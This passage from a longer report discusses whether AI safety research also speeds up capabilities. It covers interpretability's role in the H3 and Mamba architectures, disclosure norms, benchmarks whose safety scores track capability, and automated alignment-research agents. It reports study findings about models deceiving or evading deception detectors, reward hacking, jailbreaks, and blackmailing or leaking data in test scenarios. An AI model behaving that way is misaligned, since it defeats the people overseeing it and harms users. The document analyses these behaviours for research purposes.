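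The induction head work gave the team more reason to expect that a layer that passed these tests would also be good at language. Without it, they might still have chosen associative recall, because the test was available and attention was known to be good at it.

The size of H3's gain depends on the comparison. Without attention layers, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points of perplexity between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. With two attention layers in each, which improves both designs, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points. The team behind Gated State Spaces came up with the idea of mixing in attention. The two tests were also an imperfect guide to language quality, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both but had worse perplexity.

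The tests may matter more than the layer. Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked in the same order on their artificial tasks as on ordinary text, although the tasks needed only two-layer models. If that holds more widely, designers can reject bad ideas for very little money. A commenter on Soares's writing about interpretability reported a related argument that researchers, who have mostly improved architectures by trial and error, may look to interpretability for hints as models become more expensive to train.

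In 2023, H3 seemed unlikely to lead to much. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two architectures, presented them as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but did not expect designs of this type to become the state of the art. In the comments, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, said that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models.

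That record looks weaker now. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu released an architecture called Mamba. Its basic block builds on H3, and they again tested it on an induction head task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) lists later state space models among the competitive alternatives to transformers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers, and Nemotron-H has up to 56 billion parameters. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA, uses a successor to Hyena. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those contain anything similar.

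Even so, probably only a small part of the capability gain is due to the 2022 discovery. Mamba's main improvement was to let the state space model's settings depend on its input text. Each step from induction heads to Granite also drew on other ideas, and the people involved might have got there by another route.

### Three paths from interpretability to capabilities

H3 was one reason Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, examined in April 2023 whether people should publish interpretability research. They described three ways such research could raise capabilities. First, an attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. Second, a finding might motivate somebody else's capabilities work. They knew of two cases, both involving induction heads, and the researchers involved had confirmed the connection.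 Third, interpretability tools might let developers see quickly whether a model has learned a concept, so they could train it well in fewer attempts.

They guessed that interpretability is useful for capabilities in proportion to how useful it is for safety, because better tools give more insight for either purpose. If so, the lack of harm so far is weak reassurance, since it may only mean that the tools were not yet good enough to be useful for anything. The evidence on safety fits this. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability had produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in practice, and that developers still mostly trained, tested and debugged models without looking inside them.

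Proportional growth raises the stakes but does not by itself make the work harmful, because the ratio of safety to capability stays the same.

The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed widely. One thought that publishing almost all of this work was clearly good and that other issues were much more important. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks interpretable often make them perform worse, so in those cases there is no capability gain to offset. He also thought that work too risky to publish often shouldn't be done at all.

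Neel Nanda wanted a large, thriving field and thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice of what to publish, and he advised beginners not to worry, because an unsupervised first project will probably not produce a real advance. But he thought it was worth asking before publishing whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without also improving anyone's understanding of models.

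Lucius Bushnaq was more worried. He thought that to align AI, people probably need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand. He saw a high risk that such knowledge would greatly improve capabilities, because people had found current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork and were probably nowhere near the limits of their hardware and data. He wanted researchers to set up ways to share results confidentially before the need arose.

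### Soares on closing results

Soares, whose argument about serial time counts against much dual-effect research, is more favourable to interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he called it some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected a successful field to find serious capability improvements before it learned enough to prevent a catastrophe, so he thought it would have to become private before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He also thought anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, which does more direct harm.

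In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that transparency research had had almost no effect on capabilities, judging by the record, and asked for one substantial advance in state-of-the-art AI that it had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena as an example. The commenter also wanted to settle such disputes by measuring safety and general capabilities separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. The exchange settles little, because Hyena was not state of the art, and measuring the models that Olsson and colleagues studied would have shown no capability gain.

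The strongest objection to Soares's proposal came from a commenter who thought the value of interpretability lies in tools, which improve like cars or software libraries, through thousands of small changes by people who use them. If its value lay in one great insight instead, a small group could keep the insight private and lose little. Looking five years ahead, the commenter preferred a world with tools that let any developer look inside a model, and with capabilities six months further along, to a world with neither. In the race model, that world is better only if the tools save safety researchers more than six months. Another commenter warned that if cautious people hold back, the fastest developers will be those who assume that a more capable AI is automatically a safe one.

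In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a critic argued that a general insight will benefit capabilities more than safety, because more people work on capabilities and capabilities are easier to improve. The critic recommended studying something narrower, such as the values a model has learned. Someone pointed out in reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a workable approach to a hard safety problem could help a great deal. Others defended broad research because it can uncover problems that nobody knew to look for.

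### When rare effects decide the answer

Hobbhahn and Chan expected most findings to do little for safety or capabilities and a few to do a great deal. This makes a typical outcome a poor guide to whether a project is worth the risk.

Take an invented project that adds 3 units to safety. It adds 1 unit to capability with 95% probability and 100 units with 5% probability. The ratio of safety to capability is 3 in the common case and 0.03 in the rare one, so the average ratio is

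0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 2.85.

If the threshold ratio is 1, the project seems to pass easily. But its expected capability gain is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95,

and the ratio of its expected gains is 3/5.95, or about 0.50, so it fails. Averaging the ratios goes wrong because a ratio can't fall below zero. The rare case counts as one bad score, however large the damage. The expected change in risk depends on the expected gains, at least while the sensitivities stay constant.

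The project helps 95% of the time but is harmful on average. It breaks even when the chance of the large capability gain is about 2%, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely for a particular piece of research. A good track record is only weak evidence that the chance is low, because even if every project carried a 5% chance, 20 in a row would all be harmless about 36% of the time. It would take nearly 150 harmless projects in a row to be 95% confident that the chance is below 2%. Interpretability's good record by 2023 was therefore compatible with the field being harmful on average. Chan made a similar point about H3, arguing that so few capability ideas last that each case provides little evidence, while a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

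A rare breakthrough could also bring large safety gains. If it adds 100 units to capability and at least 62 to safety, the project's expected safety gain is at least equal to its expected capability gain, and the project reaches the threshold. Hobbhahn and Chan's guess that the two kinds of usefulness rise together therefore matters most in this rare case. The worrying discovery is one that helps engineers build a better network but reveals little about what the network is doing.

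Researchers can also review a result before releasing it. If they withhold every dangerous result they recognise, and withholding a result removes both its safety and its capabilities gains, they would have to recognise about 61% of the dangerous results for the project to break even. That might be achievable for a new architecture, but it is doubtful for something like induction heads, whose use for capabilities depended on what another team was trying to build.

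### Choosing the readers

Hobbhahn and Chan listed four levels of publication, each with more readers than the last: a private document for a few trusted people, a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, a paper on a public preprint server, and a paper at a major conference. They thought a fairly small group of researchers would produce most of the direct safety benefit, while most people in machine learning are paid or otherwise rewarded for improving capabilities. Wider publication still brings in newcomers, gives the field academic standing and exposes mistakes.

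Each audience has a different mix of interests, so one finding can lower risk at one level and raise it at another. The figures below are invented, and the threshold ratio is again 1, so the net gain is safety minus capability.

| Release | Safety gain | Capability gain | Ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | +2.7 |
| Alignment forum | 7 | 4 | 1.75 | +3.0 |
| Preprint server | 9 | 8 | 1.13 | +1.0 |
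| Major conference | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | −2.0 |

The private document has by far the best ratio of safety to capability, but the forum post lowers risk more because many more safety researchers see it. The preprint also passes the test, but it is still a mistake because, compared with the forum post, it adds 2 units of safety and 4 of capability, a ratio of 0.5. Researchers should therefore judge each increase in readership by the safety and capability it adds.

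Researchers also don't fully control who reads their work. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that a forum post by Nanda circulated widely among academics after a social media thread went viral. If the forum post in the example has a 20% chance of reaching the conference's whole audience, its expected net gain drops to 2.0 and the private document becomes the better choice. A private document also leaves open the option to publish later, whereas nobody can withdraw a result once it is on the internet. The case for waiting is weaker if others are about to publish the same finding.

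Hobbhahn and Chan suggested more caution with fundamental insights that could change how people design or train networks than with methods for detecting a concept inside a model or another example of a known mechanism. By that standard, the work on induction heads called for caution. One commenter thought the Anthropic research programme behind it was excellent but probably harmful to publish, because it had attracted people who wanted better architectures as well as people who wanted to understand existing ones. The commenter would have recruited researchers through invitation-only workshops instead. Nanda was surprised that the commenter saw so little benefit in publishing, since the work had drawn many people into useful interpretability research.

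Closed circles have practical problems. When asked how a closed circle could work outside a single organisation, the same commenter had no good answer for independent researchers and suggested a website where authors choose who can read each paper. Private results also receive less criticism, so an apparent safety gain may be an error that nobody caught.

### Interpretability as part of training

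In 2022 the capability gain came from outsiders who borrowed an idea. Developers can also use interpretability directly, the path for which Hobbhahn and Chan had no examples. A review by Sharkey and colleagues describes several possible or early uses, all of which would interest even a company with no concern for safety. Developers can speed up a model by finding computations it could skip without changing its answer. They can choose better training data by tracing an answer back to the examples that influenced it. They can also watch for sudden drops in training error that coincide with new abilities, a use for which the review cites the work on induction heads.

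Some newer methods have a clearer safety purpose. In 2025, Anthropic researchers and their colleagues found patterns of internal activity in small open models that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. They could use these patterns to flag training data likely to encourage a trait, and to make a model less likely to acquire it. This improves safety by most definitions, and it also makes the product better. When testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether it then behaved worse. That use of interpretability advances capabilities much less, because the developer learns about the model without improving it.

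Using a tool to train a model may make it less useful for testing that model. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that developers would train models against published methods for detecting deception. A model might then avoid the signs those methods detect and still deceive people in ways nobody had thought of. The developer would see a better safety score but have less reason to trust it. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed keeping some tests in reserve. Nanda expected interpretability-assisted RLHF to help both safety and capabilities, and thought researchers should try it partly to find out whether it makes failures harder to see.

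Interpretability research can also do harm when people overestimate what it has achieved. Sharkey and colleagues cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a British House of Lords committee in 2023 that recent advances had resolved AI's "black box" problem. They call the claim false and say that people used the field's modest progress to lobby against regulation. So a correct finding can reduce safety even if nobody uses it to build a better model.

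## Safety benchmarks: attempts to measure the difference

The disputes over RLHF and interpretability relied mostly on guesses about how much a project had added to safety and to capabilities. Some researchers have tried to measure these amounts. A safety benchmark might measure how well a model resists attacks or avoids false claims, while a capability benchmark measures its general ability. The two are hard to separate because a more capable model often scores higher on both benchmarks.

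### The trend-line test

The plot of anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy by Hendrycks and Mazeika offers a way to separate the two. Its trend line predicts a model's safety score from its capability score, so a method's contribution to safety is the distance by which it lifts a model above the line:

distance above the line = safety score − (a + b × capability score),

where a is the line's starting height and b is its slope.

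The safety score in this plot is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as stranger than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. At perfect accuracy on ImageNet, the trend line reaches only about 88%. If the trend continues that far, a model that labelled every ordinary photograph correctly would still misrank about one in eight pairs of anomalous and normal inputs. Better accuracy alone would then never produce a perfect detector, and methods that lift models above the line would be needed.

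Researchers draw the line through past models, so its position depends on which models they include. If every developer adopts a safety method, the method's benefit will look like ordinary progress to anyone who draws a new line through later models. The distance above the line also doesn't measure speed or expense, so a method can lift a model well above the line and still be too slow or expensive for anyone to use.

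### Risk sheets

Many effects of research do not appear on any plot. To cover these, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can attach to a paper. Eight items concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is a space for doubts. Some need a written answer. In one, for example, researchers describe a way the work could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Others are checkboxes, such as one to tick if the work advances a task that capabilities researchers already study.

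Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, including two of their own. One of their own introduced text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. They acknowledged on its sheet that the team had modified a popular software library to make a language model run faster, which helps capabilities research. They left the relevant box empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. This is a replaceability argument, and they did not estimate how much faster the field moved.

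Another sheet covers adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered pictures. The method adds no capability, since it lowers accuracy on normal pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. But the sheet's box for work that conflicts with capabilities or profit is ticked, with a note that most image classifiers in real use do without adversarial training. If nobody adopts a safety method because it reduces capability, its actual safety gain may be close to zero.

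Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) also used the sheet in *The Expertise Problem*, which studied RLHF with feedback from people who have different areas of expertise. They trained agents on feedback from four simulated teachers, each reliable about different situations. On a simulated walking task, the average final reward was 259 when the algorithm picked teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the most reliable one. The reward measures both how well the agent learned from its teachers and how well it walked, so the experiment could not separate a gain in safety from a gain in capability.

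Their sheet describes effects in both directions. Better learning from feedback could help people give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and might eventually help automate alignment research. It could also improve language models and let people with less expertise train advanced systems for harmful purposes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman expected improvements of this kind to lower existential risk on net, but said they were uncertain. They also said the details of their project were unlikely to outweigh a reader's existing view of RLHF. The sheet made their reasoning easy to check, but whether the work lowered risk on net still depended on the question that divided Christiano and Habryka.

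### How Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks

One question on the sheet asks whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how good people are at the skill in question. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a similar question about AI models. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Hendrycks and Mazeika were among them. Their method had four steps:

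1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. They found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
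3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If n models have no tied scores and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

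Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about 0%. The team repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, and found that the first component accounted for 78.3% of the variation in that group. They also compared safety scores with the computation used in training, where they could estimate it.

To help interpret the results, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% among the chat models. They called correlations below 40% low.

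They then tested two benchmarks that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups. In Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and say which they prefer. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with the capability score, and Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1% correlation.

The 67.5% average makes these figures look slightly more striking than they are, because it compares single benchmarks with each other, while the capability score combines 12 benchmarks and so contains less random error. The 12 benchmarks correlate with the capability score at about 83% on average, although this is somewhat inflated because each is part of the score. MT-Bench is a little below that average. Chatbot Arena is level with MATH, a set of competition problems that has the lowest correlation of the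 12, at 61.5%. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena still resemble capability benchmarks more than anything distinct from capability.

### High, low and negative correlations

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral judgements, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Among benchmarks often used in research on scalable oversight, it was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

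The table shows benchmarks with low or negative correlations among chat models, along with the base-model results. A negative number means that more capable models tended to have worse safety scores.

| Area | What the benchmark tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stereotypes in pairs of sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| Bias | Unequal decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% | 14.1% |
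| Bias | Assumptions when the facts are unclear (BBQ Ambiguous) | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| Calibration | Gap between confidence and accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Following rules | Rules under deliberate attack (RuLES Red Team) | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts written by people | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts written by another AI model (TAP) | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| Jailbreaks | Computer-optimised strings of text (GCG) | −28.4% | −61.5% |
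| Machine ethics | Power-seeking in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46.1% | −54.3% |
| Machine ethics | Repeating the user's opinions (sycophancy) | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Weapons | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | −88.6% | −90.6% |

The calibration row uses accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in place of the capability score.

Safety scores can correlate negatively with capabilities for different reasons. WMDP consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone build a weapon, and its safety score is the share of wrong answers. Because a model that knows more science usually knows more dangerous science, this scoring method almost guarantees a strong negative correlation. A very weak model scores well only because it doesn't know the answers. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative, because a model can answer correctly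 without agreeing with the user. If the trend continues, sycophancy will get worse as models become more capable unless someone works on it.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Among base models, the more capable ones gave harmful answers to jailbreaks much more often, perhaps because they were better at producing any kind of answer. The correlation was much weaker among chat models, many of which developers had trained to refuse. On two of the bias benchmarks, the correlation with capabilities was positive for one kind of model and negative for the other. Ren and colleagues found that base and chat models generally gave similar results, but these exceptions show that a correlation can depend on how developers train their models as well as on the benchmark.

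### How the scoring rule changes the result

Two measures of calibration differed widely in how strongly they correlated with accuracy. Among chat models, the correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. It was 20.1% for RMS calibration error on the same questions.

The reason is that the Brier score combines two things. Suppose a model attaches a confidence c to an answer and is right with probability P when it does so. The expected score is then

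(P − c)² + P(1 − P),

where the first part is calibration error and the second depends only on accuracy. Consider one model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and lower is better. The overconfident model therefore wins on a measure that people use for calibration, because it knows more. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first part, ranks the two models correctly.

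TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depends on how answers are scored. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 32.8% among chat models when the models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether they were truthful. A model can do well on that measure by saying "I have no comment". Requiring answers to be informative as well removed the credit for such replies and made the score more meaningful, but the correlation rose to 72.9%.

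The same choice arises for dangerous requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that most safety evaluations count refusals, although recent work also considers whether a safe answer is helpful, for instance whether it explains why the model can't comply. Counting only refusals gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Counting helpfulness corrects this, but a more capable model will probably give better explanations and so score higher.

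*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

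### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They suggest it happens because people tend to treat anything a safety team releases as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that appeal to funders.

Their clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions leave out the facts needed to answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others supply the facts and mainly test reading comprehension. Scores on this second set had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators had presented these questions as a point of comparison for the first set, but Google DeepMind reported the score on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models. A developer could raise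 that score by training a larger model, without addressing bias.

One remedy is to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that anomaly detection researchers often do this, and that the Brier score can be a fair measure of calibration when the model stays the same. They doubt this practice will last once a benchmark becomes popular, because anyone who wants a higher score can get one by using a better model. They recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and try to keep it low.

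They also use the correlations to advise researchers on what to study. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so researchers should work on problems that won't. Much of the safety gain is replaceable, in the sense used for RLHF. This is a good reason to study sycophancy rather than misconceptions, but a weaker reason to dismiss work on a correlated problem, since a solution could still matter if the problem would otherwise persist until dangerous systems exist.

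Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research on machine learning safety. For each disputed area, they give intuitive arguments on both sides, then show that correlations varied in ways the arguments did not settle. But they did not report a test in which alignment theorists tried to predict the correlations, and did not measure whether research based on theory had reduced any risk. Their results are strong evidence against using MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena as a measure of alignment, but much weaker evidence against trying to align AI systems, because, as they point out, current benchmarks may miss the dangerous cases that worry alignment researchers.

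### Newer models

The 26 chat models are now old. The strongest were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, both from 2024, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o because the team could not run all its tests on them. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of a single model, Qwen-1.5, so the sample provided less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would have. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. This makes it hard to separate "low" correlations from "moderate" ones, although values near 80% or −80% are clearly far from zero.

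More recent studies test the general idea on different benchmarks instead of repeating the original measurements. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, had a 71% correlation with MMLU. The share of safe records that models correctly recognised had only a 16% correlation with MMLU, down from 85% with the first nine models.

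Another result disappeared in a larger sample. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed worse at resisting harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. A benchmark's correlation with capability may therefore be due to chance when it is calculated from only a few models.

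The harmful tasks came from AgentHarm, which scores how much of each task an agent completes. The smallest Llama model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best safety score on these tasks, at 0.89 out of 1. It was also the worst at recognising safe behaviour and among the weakest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying and failing, so some of the model's apparent safety may be incompetence, in which case it would disappear as the model improved.

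Evidence about how models tend to behave is mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into a single measure of knowledge and found that models with higher scores were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding these behaviours was −44%, a result they treated as exploratory. Both studies give some support to the earlier finding that capability does not automatically bring better behaviour.

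They also illustrate how unclear the categories are. PropensityBench took its capability measure from Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena. Ren and colleagues had tested Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark and GPQA as a scalable oversight benchmark. Their results support using both to measure capability.

### From a correlation to the effect of a method

Comparing many models cannot show what a particular piece of research does, because the models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these could affect both safety and capability scores. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 frontier models in 10 languages. Across all combinations of model and language, the correlation between scores on a multilingual version of MMLU and the rate of successful attacks was −47%, meaning that more capable models tended to be safer. The correlation shrank to −3% after the researchers removed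 the average differences between models and between languages. A model that was unusually good at a particular language was hardly any safer in that language. The original correlation came from broader differences, which might include how much safety training each developer did.

A correlation can also miss a large effect. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was only weakly related to accuracy among both base models and chat models, yet it was 11.5% higher on average in chat models. Chat training apparently made models worse at judging their own certainty, but the correlations within each group don't show this.

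A small invented example shows how a method can make real safety progress on a benchmark that tracks capability perfectly. Five models have these scores:

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 45 |
| C | 30 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 55 |
| E | 50 | 60 |

The two rankings are identical, so their correlation is 100%. The trend line is safety = 35 + 0.5 × capability, so each extra point of capability comes with half a point more safety.

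Two teams each raise model C's safety score from 50 to 58. The first team uses a larger network, which raises capability from 30 to 46. The line predicts a safety score of 35 + 23 = 58 for that capability, so the team has made no progress beyond the trend. The second team uses a new training method that raises capability only to 32. The line predicts 51, so the model's score is 7 points above the line. The two results would look equally good to someone who saw only the safety scores.

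If the second team's version replaces model C, the safety ranking of C and D changes places. The sum of d² is 2, and the correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 90%.

If all five developers then adopt the method and get the same gains, the rankings match again and the correlation returns to 100%, although every model is now 7 points above the old line. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to check a new model's capability before crediting its safety score to safety research, but it is no reason to think that differential progress on the benchmark is impossible.

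A low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the share of a model's answers that begin with a vowel is unrelated to safety and probably unrelated to capability too. Random error also lowers correlations. If four fifths of the variation in a benchmark's scores were noise, a true correlation of 80% would appear as about 36%, low enough that the benchmark might seem to measure a distinct safety property. Designers who seek low correlations therefore also need evidence that their benchmark gives consistent results and predicts something harmful.

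Rank correlation also ignores the size of a gain. If the five models' safety scores had been 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5, the correlation would still have been 100%, but even a huge increase in capability would hardly have changed the safety score. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at slopes, and considered a benchmark most open to safetywashing when both correlation and slope were high.

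### From a score to risk

The second team's method added 8 points of safety and 2 of capability, a ratio of 4. One can convert the points into months to compare that ratio with a threshold ratio. If the field normally gains 6 points of safety and 10 of capability a year, the method is worth 16 months of progress on the safety benchmark and 2.4 months on the capability benchmark. In the race model, that looks like an excellent trade.

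But these figures only measure months of progress on two benchmarks. If the safety benchmark measures how politely a chatbot declines rude requests, 16 months of progress on it may bring people no closer to controlling a dangerous system. The 2.4-month figure also excludes whatever other people build with the method. Nobody has yet shown how many points on any of these benchmarks correspond to a one-percentage-point change in catastrophic risk.

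## Automated alignment researchers: tools that speed up both kinds of work

An AI agent can work to improve a score on a safety benchmark, even though the benchmark may be a poor measure of catastrophic risk. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude could use such scores to do part of an alignment researcher's job. If they can, similar agents can probably speed up capabilities research too. Whether they lower risk then depends on whether they speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

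### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The study covered ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success
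- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks.

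The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0%, so agents could not succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

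For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, a tool that tests a model in longer simulated conversations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

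This comparison favours the agents. They could try a method, see its score and revise it, while the people submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is too high on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's capabilities, so the agents had only a low score to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid each person $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

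The first version of the study, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods as preserving general capability. In the later version, the claims are more modest and the wording is "largely preserving". The study rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A method could still pass if it caused smaller losses in those areas, damaged other abilities or raised capability. The check therefore shows that the safety gains did not come with large losses in those three areas, but it does not show how far the gains exceeded what a more capable model would have achieved anyway.

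A smaller experiment tested more directly how a laboratory might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution reached 65% on a Petri alignment score using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Petri measured the same ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so the result provides little evidence about failures nobody had listed.

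### The same kind of agent in capabilities research

Little in this procedure is specific to safety. Someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with programming tests would have an automated capabilities researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the necessary skills have improved. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, AI systems in 2024 could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later, they had reached the top of the benchmark's range.

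In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. At level 3, Claude does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and 26% was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached level 5.

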